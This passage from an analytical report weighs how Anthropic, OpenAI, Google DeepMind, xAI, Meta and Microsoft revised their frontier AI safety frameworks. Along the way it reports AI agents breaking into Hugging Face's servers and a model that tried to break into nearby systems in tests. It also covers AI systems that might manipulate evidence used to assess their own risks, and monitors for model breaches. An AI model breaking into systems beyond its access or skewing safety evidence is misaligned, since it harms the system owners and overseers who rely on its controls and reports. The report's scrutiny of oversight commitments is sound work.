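Karnofsky thinks the main reason for the change was instead a design flaw. Anthropic had derived its goals from what would make the risk low, without asking whether it could achieve them. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and says the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by the time it happened. Resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be hard but possible, and he credits the policy with getting many parts of the company to cooperate on it. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching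 the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without a pause or something close to one. Staff were left to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary, gradual improvements.

He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below the next thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He says he means psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Outsiders can't check his account, but it deserves more weight than a claim that flatters the company because it is awkward for someone in his position to admit.

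Even so, Anthropic could have dealt with that pressure in other ways, such as by keeping the commitment to pause and letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Dropping the commitment made it easier for the company to assess its models honestly, but it also reduced the effect of those assessments on what the company does.

The difficulty was also not entirely new. Karnofsky says that when he was first promoting these policies, he thought it would be impossible to protect model weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He expected companies to object to whatever they couldn't do, and hoped to "figure something out" if regulation never came. He wasn't working at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, so the company may have learned this later than he did, but what it learned mostly confirmed an existing doubt.

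The timing of version 3.0 is less suspicious than that of version 2.2. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 removed that threshold, but crossing it would not have forced a pause. Anthropic already had the required security and would only have had to add a written case about misalignment. It had also promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its strongest models without waiting to determine whether they had crossed the threshold, and it released one on February 10. Its models were further from the thresholds that could have forced a pause.

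Version 3.0 partly meets the evidence test. Anthropic's experience supports replacing rigid lists of controls and shows that the thresholds were hard to measure, but the case for dropping the pause rests on forecasts about ASL-4 and about competitors. The revision doesn't meet the burden test. Anthropic had adopted the ASL-3 protections when it could not rule out a danger, and it dropped the pause on evidence no stronger than it had then.

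### What people thought they had been promised

Critics accept that the policy was always open to revision, but they expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not remove the if-then structure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers it misleading to treat the change as a natural development of a "living document". The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another company carelessly crossed a threshold, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic could be the first to cross a threshold without the recommended safeguards, and might then add a lot to the risk.

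The dispute over what staff had said centers on a reply by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, to a critic who had complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger called the conditions "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause whenever safety procedures fell behind, and accused the critic of not having read the document. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said his reply had addressed only whether the policy made the conditions clear, not whether Anthropic might later change them.

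That is correct on a narrow reading, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause, and a reader of the answer would reasonably have concluded that it would pause under those conditions. According to Habryka, Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, an allusion to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't give in to temptation. Habryka also recalls staff saying that they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving this kind of impression, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

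These conversations show that people relied on the commitment, which raises the standard of proof for dropping it. They are weaker evidence about good faith in February 2026, because employees may have sincerely believed in 2023 that the company would pause. Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question.

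Some people at Anthropic describe the rewrite as a response to disappointment. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". That is a more modest claim than saying it had found a flaw in the policy, and it probably describes what changed more accurately.

Even Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing this in advance. A quiet revision just before a release would have been much worse.

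### Do the additions make up for the pause?

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. The company has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make that model's contribution look small. It also has to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report.

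Anthropic based this requirement on its experience with a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which it found useful. Karnofsky adds that staff who later wanted to weaken a safeguard often heard that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This pressure works without a threat to pause, and it applies even to changes too small to trigger a pause.

The other addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress, keep old versions online, and report any goals it changes or misses. One goal is to find more weaknesses in its safeguards than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program do. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or models.

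The first recorded changes came on April 2, 2026, 37 days after the Roadmap appeared. Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out. This is how the Roadmap should work, since each change came with a reason and the research goal became more demanding. But a goal that a company can meet in five weeks was probably close to completion when it was set, and outsiders can't judge an internal report. A better test will come when Anthropic misses an important goal and has to choose between admitting it and lowering the target.

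Karnofsky concedes that it is an open question whether the Roadmap will motivate staff as strongly as the old requirements did. He thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews are enough to get most things done, and that people work harder toward a goal they can reach.

Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends heavily on how likely Anthropic was to keep its promise to pause. Suppose a pause would have prevented 100 units of harm, and the new reports and goals will prevent 4. The old promise was worth 2 units if there was a 2 percent chance that the company would have paused, and 10 units if the chance was 10 percent, so the exchange was worthwhile only in the first case. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own, which puts him nearer 2 percent. Anyone who believed Hubinger in 2023 would have chosen a number well above 10 percent.

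Anthropic could also have made the additions while keeping its commitment to pause. Karnofsky replies that staff can't follow two conflicting lists of priorities, one based on what is achievable and the other on what would make the risk low. That is a fair objection to combining the old policy with the Roadmap, but a weaker one for the Risk Reports. He admits that the reports conflict less with the old policy, though he fears the threat of a pause would have distorted them.

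Williams and Freund decline to say whether the revision will do more good than harm, which they think depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react. The revision partly meets the two-way test. The reports and outside reviews expose Anthropic to criticism it could have avoided, but 93 percent of its changes to existing commitments loosened them.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4: the thresholds move

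Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, twice redefining the threshold for automated AI research. The company measures progress partly in effective compute, which combines growth in the size of training runs with improvements in how efficiently developers use them. In version 2.2, it estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms multiplied this by 2.8 and improvements after training by another 3, for a total of about 35-fold a year. A model would cross the threshold if two years of such growth happened in one, which means 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Version 3.0 kept the standard of two years of progress in one but left out these figures.

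Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if AI progress reaches double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and that the trend could lead to still faster progress. The July revision, version 3.4, also requires progress in the second case to be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly.

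Suppose that effective compute would now grow tenfold a year without help from AI, and that the fastest sustained rate in the past was 35-fold. With AI's help, it grows 120-fold. Under the April definition, the threshold is 10 × 10, or 100-fold, so the models have crossed it. Under the July definition, they would also have to reach 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, so they fall far short. The July condition can make the threshold harder to reach by this route, but never easier.

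Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that steady or slowing progress may simply continue as before. That is a sensible purpose for the threshold, but the new condition excludes more than the explanation covers, since growth in the example has clearly sped up and still doesn't qualify. Anthropic also made a change that the changelog doesn't mention. It now requires that further acceleration "seems likely", whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could" lead to it.

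The threshold in version 3.0 also used past progress as its baseline, so the July revision largely reversed an April change that had made the threshold potentially easier to cross. Anthropic therefore understated the April changes when it called them "mostly clarificatory". A reader who compares only versions 3.1 and 3.4 will overestimate how much the company loosened the threshold over the whole period.

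In the policy's recommendations for this level, Anthropic warns that AI systems may be doing much of the research used to assess their own risks, and might manipulate the evidence. Both definitions based on the rate of progress may also miss this, because it could happen while overall progress is steady.

The definition began to matter within months, because in November METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Crossing the full threshold can require outside review and trigger the remaining promises to delay, so Anthropic still has a reason to prefer a high threshold, even without the old commitment to pause.

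In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, make weapons with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19. Now a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, one of a few hundred, whom such a team would otherwise need from designing the weapon through to using it. A model that greatly speeds up a team's work but doesn't remove its need for a specialist would have crossed the old threshold but doesn't cross the new one. The new threshold is also stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons whose effects would be about as bad as COVID-19.

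The new definition is easier to apply because it specifies a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and compares what they could do with what was possible using the best models of 2023. It also resembles the definition in version 2.2, which involved raising entry-level PhD biologists to the level of a world-class state program. Anthropic may have concluded that its February definition was too vague. But its only explanation is that the new threshold will "better track the threat model of concern", which it could say whether the threshold had become stricter or looser.

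The remaining changes were smaller. Version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in situations where the policy doesn't require it. The company was already free to do this, so the statement commits it to very little. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave up some control by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, but didn't explain why. Version 3.4 guarantees at least 200 employees access to fully unredacted Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance had this guarantee. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change. The same version requires the company to disclose when it redacts something from a public report, which it acknowledged it was already doing.

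### Can later conduct show good faith?

In October 2026, Amodei defended the rewrite by saying that Anthropic needed flexibility. Dropping any commitment makes a company more flexible, so that defense doesn't show whether the change was recalibration or backsliding. Anthropic's actions after February are more informative.

Anthropic said in its announcement that it was already testing outside review, although its models did not yet require it. METR then published several reviews that criticized the company's reasoning. Suppose 50 percent of companies that made such a change in good faith would allow critical outside reviews to be published within a year, compared with 20 percent of companies that wanted to escape scrutiny. A reader who was 50 percent confident of Anthropic's good faith should then become 71 percent confident.

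Karnofsky's account can also be roughly tested. If the threat of a pause had discouraged Anthropic from admitting to risk, its assessments should have become franker once the threat was gone. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The change fits Karnofsky's account, but more capable models could have led to it under the old policy too.

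Mowshowitz took a more cynical view in the spring. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he expects the company to use its competitors' behavior as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of risk, but promises to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The release pause that Anthropic announced in November 2026 was at most a few weeks old by early December, so it had not yet met that condition.

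A long and expensive pause would be strong evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously. It would be weaker evidence about February's decision, because a company can regret a change and make up for it later, or respond to dangers it hadn't foreseen. The old commitment also gave outsiders a reason to expect a pause before the company had decided that it wanted one, and pausing now wouldn't restore that.

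The table below gives the verdicts. For the two-way test, it shows what each revision contributes to Anthropic's record, which as a whole partly meets the test. The company has tightened its disclosure and oversight, somewhat to its own disadvantage, but has loosened most of what it had promised to do about dangerous models. The burden test doesn't apply to version 3.2, which loosened nothing important.

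| Revision | Evidence test | Reasons test | Review test | Two-way test | Burden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Not met | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
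| 3.1 (April 2026) | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Does not apply |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside |

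## How do the revisions by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft fare?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft have never published a redline of their framework revisions, so readers must trust the companies' summaries or compare the texts to learn what changed. Zhu compared the texts for nine of these revisions and recorded what each company told readers about them.

| Revision | Material changes | Clearly announced | Announced too vaguely | Not identified | Loosened commitments clearly announced |
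|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 11 of 30 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0 of 17 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 5 of 11 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 1 of 9 |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–2026 | 88 | No account | No account | No account | 0 of 43 |

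Google DeepMind clearly announced none of the 23 commitments it loosened, but 11 of the 17 it tightened.

### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it sixteen months later with a version that includes a twelve-item changelog. On Zhu's strict reading, 57 percent of OpenAI's changes were silent, though this was the lowest share of any developer.

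The changelog does mention the best-known change, which was to stop tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. In the beta, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. It says the framework covers only severe harms, and persuasion doesn't meet its five criteria for tracking a capability. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

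That is a reason, but OpenAI introduced those criteria in the same revision and doesn't say which of them persuasion fails. The criteria also don't explain why OpenAI removed persuasion completely, because it created a second list, Research Categories, for capabilities that fail them but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to that list and gave specific reasons, such as the difficulty of studying nuclear weapons without classified information. A model that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything would seem to belong there too, since it could persuade a laboratory worker to hand over a pathogen. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond to many of the problems with persuasion but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking the risk.

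OpenAI has since partly restored coverage of harmful manipulation in a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. That is better than nothing, but OpenAI gets little credit for it under the two-way test, which discounts changes that a law requires.

None of the twelve items mentions a new footnote about models that OpenAI derives from one it has already tested. OpenAI may train the tested model further (fine-tuning), train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation), or store its weights less precisely (quantization). If the tested model was below the High threshold, the derived model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly.

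This exemption avoids a lot of unnecessary testing when the original model is far below the threshold, but it is risky when the original is close. Suppose the company with a virology threshold of 60 percent has a model that scores 58, and fine-tuning typically moves a model's score by 3 points in either direction. Each fine-tuned version has about a 25 percent chance of reaching 60. If the company makes ten versions and their scores vary independently, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold is about 95 percent. A gain of 2 or 3 points would not count as a significant increase, so the company might never retest any of the new versions. If the original had scored 40, the exemption would be almost harmless. OpenAI could have limited the footnote to models well below the threshold.

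The changelog also omits the change to outside access. In the beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its model releases. Under the new version, it works with outside evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It sets similar conditions on having outsiders attack its safeguards. OpenAI may still invite outsiders as often as before, but inviting nobody would no longer break a commitment. This change is the hardest of the three to defend because OpenAI published no reason for it.

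Readers could also misunderstand an item that the changelog does include. It presents the Research Categories as new and lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication among them. But OpenAI had tracked both in the beta under a category called Model Autonomy, as it explains in a box several pages earlier. Someone who read only the changelog would think OpenAI had started paying attention to these abilities, when it had moved them to a less demanding list.

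OpenAI was more candid about a mistake in how it judged safeguards. Under the beta, it repeated its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls "flawed". A model that refuses test questions will get a low score even if a determined attacker could still get the answers another way. OpenAI now tests each safeguard separately. This is a clear case of recalibration, because the company identified what was wrong with the old method and chose one that serves the same purpose better.

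Critics can reasonably say that OpenAI's framework improved while its commitments weakened. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version "clearly better", partly because it takes the danger of misaligned models inside the company seriously. But the commentary also says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. By Zhu's count, OpenAI loosened 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it materially changed.

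OpenAI's revision partly meets the evidence test. OpenAI had learned that its way of judging safeguards didn't work, but it cites no finding about persuasion, derived models or outside access. The revision only partly meets the reasons test because the list of changes is incomplete. In its announcement, OpenAI thanks external researchers but doesn't name them or publish their conclusions, so outsiders can't check whether the revision meets the review test. The revision doesn't meet the burden test, because OpenAI's arguments for the changes that loosened its commitments were no stronger than its arguments for the improvements.

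### August 2026: OpenAI tightens its practice before its framework

OpenAI's next major change began with two developments. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On August 18, OpenAI said that the two developments called for a broader approach than its current framework, and that it would "evolve" the document.

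OpenAI added protections without waiting for the new text. It now requires stronger isolation for any research system that runs code written by a model, so that breaking into one system doesn't give access to the internet or to the rest of the company's network. It applies the strictest version of these rules to Astra and to all work on cybersecurity.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. It previously focused on the activities it considered riskiest, and admits that it didn't monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Since August 7 it has also monitored every other use of Astra with tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff,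 who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

These measures took substantial time and computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on August 28, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing power. OpenAI's own estimate applies more narrowly, only to the inference (the computing a model uses while it runs) being monitored. If the monitored systems used 1,000 chips for inference, the monitoring would need roughly another 200, however many chips the company had elsewhere.

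OpenAI has restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities and acknowledges that this will also affect legitimate users by preventing some work to defend their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's tighter security is weak evidence of good faith, because almost any company would tighten security after a public break-in. If, say, 90 percent of honest developers and 70 percent of biased ones would do so, a reader who was 50 percent confident in OpenAI's honesty should become only 56 percent confident. The warning about Astra is better evidence, because it came from internal evaluations that outsiders knew nothing about. OpenAI could have delayed that announcement until it was certain, and kept training in the meantime.

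OpenAI may have done less than its framework requires. Under the April 2025 text, when a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI told the press that it would "slow down" development of its Astra model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). As of August 18, many of the systems working on Astra were still paused, but some training continued under the stricter rules.

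OpenAI has two possible defenses. It didn't conclude that Astra was Critical until September 1, and by then it had described the safeguards that such a model needs. And the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified those safeguards. But OpenAI never added a Critical standard to the framework, which contains detailed examples only for the High level. Outsiders therefore can't tell what standard Astra had to meet before its development could continue.

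The same gap makes Astra's release hard to judge. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the July incident, Astra never tried to break into nearby systems, whereas Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 percent of them. These are large improvements, and OpenAI has other safeguards in case the model fails to refuse. But without a published standard, nobody outside the company can say whether these protections were sufficient for a Critical model. OpenAI decided they were and released Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This was 27 days after its first warning.

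In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It did not do so, and no new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. On September 28 the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The OpenAI *Safety* news page for October 7 to November 9 lists a revised Model Spec but no new Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes OpenAI's current practices but is not a new version of the framework.

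The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

Until the new framework appears, OpenAI can easily reverse the August measures. It could reduce its monitoring, for example, without changing any commitment in the Preparedness Framework. But the August announcement is specific enough for readers to check whether the new framework includes the isolation rules, the 30-minute limit, and monitoring for every model at Sol's level. Readers can also check whether it keeps the word "halt". If OpenAI replaces "halt" with "slow", it will have loosened the commitment to match what it did in August, and it will need evidence that slowing down was safe enough.

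### Google DeepMind's versions 3.0 and 3.1

In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its framework in a post about "strengthening" it. The new version did extend the framework, but Zhu found that it also loosened 17 existing commitments and tightened only 7.

DeepMind's removal of "2x" from its threshold for AI research has attracted the most attention. The number was only an example, and removing it could make the threshold stricter or looser, because DeepMind could now decide that a 50 percent acceleration is substantial or that a threefold one isn't. But readers can no longer cite the number to object to DeepMind's decision.

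A less noticed edit to the same sentence definitely loosened it. A model used to cross the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development in this way. Version 3.0 keeps only "has been used". Suppose DeepMind finishes a model that could double the speed of its research but hasn't used it yet. Under the old wording, the model has already crossed the threshold, so DeepMind should have the matching protections in place before its researchers start using it. Under the new wording, the model crosses the threshold only after it has sped up research, so the threshold no longer gives advance warning.

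Deleting "can" changes what triggers the commitment, so the change is material even if "e.g. 2x" is only an example, as someone might object to Zhu's coding.

Several smaller edits went in the same direction. The previous version named three councils with governance roles, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". It no longer lists the sources DeepMind uses to monitor models after release. A new provision lets the company decide whether to deploy a model partly by considering how much risk it adds to what competitors' models already cause. Any of these might be a sensible simplification or correction, but DeepMind did not clearly announce any of them as a loosening.

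The company can document even small changes when it chooses to. In March 2025, it added a page to version 2.0 to record that it had corrected a link.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, is much better. DeepMind tightened ten existing commitments, loosened six and added eleven. It also included a six-item list of changes. At 358 words, the list is less than half as long as the previous announcement, yet DeepMind left only 11 percent of material changes completely unidentified, compared with 41 percent for version 3.0. On the strict reading, the silent share fell from 75 to 48 percent, the lowest among the eight revisions that came with an account and that Zhu traced in full.

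But the improvement was almost entirely in how DeepMind reported tightenings. It clearly announced eight of the ten tightenings and none of the six loosenings. A company that doesn't tell readers it has loosened a commitment can't have shown them that the commitment was too strict, so neither version meets the evidence test. Both partly meet the reasons test.

### xAI publishes four revisions and explains none

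xAI released two drafts of its framework in February 2025 and new versions in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. It published no changelog, announcement or other account of any of the changes between them. Readers who didn't save the old version or look for it in an archive had no way of knowing what was different.

xAI's August 2025 revision is known for weakening its promise of outside testing to a "may". Zhu interprets the revision somewhat differently from Stelling and colleagues, reading the sentence with "may" as a separate promise about disclosure. In Zhu's view, the promise about testing survives elsewhere but is weaker because xAI changed who has to do the testing. Under either interpretation, xAI loosened its commitment to outside testing.

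xAI's June 2026 revision is a clearer example. Until then, xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie when they have a reason to. The company also planned to add thresholds for other tests. In the revision, it replaced the MASK rule with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk and includes a margin of security.

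The old threshold would have allowed a model that lied 49 percent of the time, so dropping it may have made little difference to safety. But anyone with access to the model could run the test and catch xAI breaking the rule, and nobody can do that with the new statement. If xAI had learned that MASK was a bad test or that one-half was a bad limit, it could have chosen another test or a lower limit.

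xAI's silence probably doesn't show that it was trying to hide weaker commitments. Tightenings made up 35 percent of its changes to existing commitments, compared with 6 percent for OpenAI. A company that wanted to mislead the public would have announced the tightenings. xAI's failure to announce even these suggests that it didn't think it owed anyone an explanation.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required AI developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially modifying a framework that the law covers. Zhu found 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision, including 24 loosenings. The requirement applies to xAI if the law covers this document and treats the changes as a material modification. xAI had renamed the document a "frontier artificial intelligence" framework two days before the law took effect, which suggests that it meant the document to satisfy the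 law. Zhu found no justification, though one may exist somewhere Zhu didn't look, and doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law.

None of the four revisions meets the evidence test or the reasons test. xAI gets partial credit on the two-way test for tightening some of its commitments, but it didn't explain those changes, so it is hard to say which responded to evidence and which to new laws.

xAI also replaced the August 2025 file two days after publishing it. The only difference was that it no longer listed AISI, an abbreviation for a government AI institute, among the organisations that had helped to identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. This may have corrected an honest mistake. But outside involvement is one of the main reasons to trust a safeguard, and readers who had downloaded the first file would still think the institute had taken part.

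### Meta announces its biggest loosening

In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the much longer Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Most of the changes were additions.

Meta described its most important change openly. Under the old framework, if a model reached the high-risk threshold, Meta would not release it and would work to reduce the risk to a moderate level. In the changelog, Meta wrote that the measure for such models changed "from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'"

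The two texts are closer than their labels, which make the change sound like a complete reversal. Under the old framework, Meta could already release a model after reducing its risk to moderate. The new framework still forbids release by default, and Meta can make an exception only if it has "strong additional evidence" that its protections would withstand deliberate attacks and keep the risk at moderate or below. Zhu therefore codes the revision as a mixed change, which counts as a loosening.

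Whether the change serves the old purpose depends on how Meta applies that condition. If people can use a model only through Meta's own services, Meta can monitor attacks and repair weaknesses. If Meta publishes the weights, anyone can train the refusals out of the model and Meta can't take it back, so Meta should almost never be able to meet the condition. For those models, "Deploy with mitigations" would then amount to "Do not release". The changelog entry doesn't cite anything Meta had learned about how well its protections work, so the change doesn't meet the evidence test, though it could turn out to be a reasonable recalibration.

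The changelog was less informative about the rest of the document. It has seven items for 81 material changes, and Meta clearly announced only 15 of its 57 new commitments. Meta clearly announced 45 percent of its loosenings but only 26 percent of its additions, which doesn't fit the idea that companies advertise what they add and hide what they loosen. A simpler explanation for the omissions is that seven items can't describe a document of more than 40 pages.

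Meta had been less open in March 2025, when it replaced the file with version 1.1. The new version covered a narrower range of models. It also rewrote the condition for withholding a model, which now concerned help with "a threat scenario" instead of "a catastrophic outcome". Zhu considers both edits material. The 2026 changelog is incomplete, but it is much better than replacing the file.

### Microsoft explains a change with a law that didn't require it

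Microsoft made only 21 material changes when it revised its framework in February 2026. Its six-item, 291-word changelog omits 86 percent of them on the strict reading and 62 percent on the lenient one. These are the highest omission rates for any revision that came with an account of its changes.

Microsoft moved from six-monthly to yearly discussions of how to improve its framework, writing in its changelog that this was to "align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU's code of practice do call for a review at least once a year, but a company that reviews its framework every six months already satisfies them. The stated reason is therefore true but doesn't justify the change, since the rules allow yearly reviews without ruling out more frequent ones.

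Microsoft might have found that two reviews a year were too rushed to be useful, as Anthropic said about its three-monthly assessments. That would have been a good reason for the change, but Microsoft didn't give it. Instead, it treated a legal minimum as a target, which is a risk whenever governments write weaker versions of promises that companies have already made. The revision therefore fails the evidence test and barely earns partial credit on the reasons test.

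### Which revision comes closest?

There appears to be no published independent review of any of these revisions. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone reviewed one privately, so every revision gets the same verdict on the review test. Only OpenAI, in April 2025, published enough evidence for outsiders to compare how much proof it required for loosening a commitment with how much it required for tightening one.

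OpenAI's measures of August 2026 fare best. It tightened its practice soon after it received worrying evidence and gave up a lot to do so. But it hasn't yet revised its framework, and these measures are little evidence of how it behaves when it wants to loosen a commitment.

Among the actual revisions, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 comes closest to passing. It tightened more commitments than it loosened, and DeepMind would have had to describe only 13 more changes clearly to complete its list of changes, compared with 18 for Microsoft, 24 for OpenAI and 54 for Meta. But those 13 include all six commitments that DeepMind loosened, so it comes closest mainly because it loosened so little. Meta gave readers a better opportunity than DeepMind did to argue about its most important loosening.

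| Revision | Evidence test | Reasons test | Review test | Two-way test | Burden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Partly met | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside | Partly met | Not met |
| OpenAI, August 2026 (practice only) | Met | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside | Met | Does not apply |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Not met | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside |
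| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Not met | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–2026 | Not met | Not met | Impossible to check from outside | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside |
| Meta, April 2026 | Not met | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside |
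| Microsoft, February 2026 | Not met | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside | Partly met | Impossible to check from outside |
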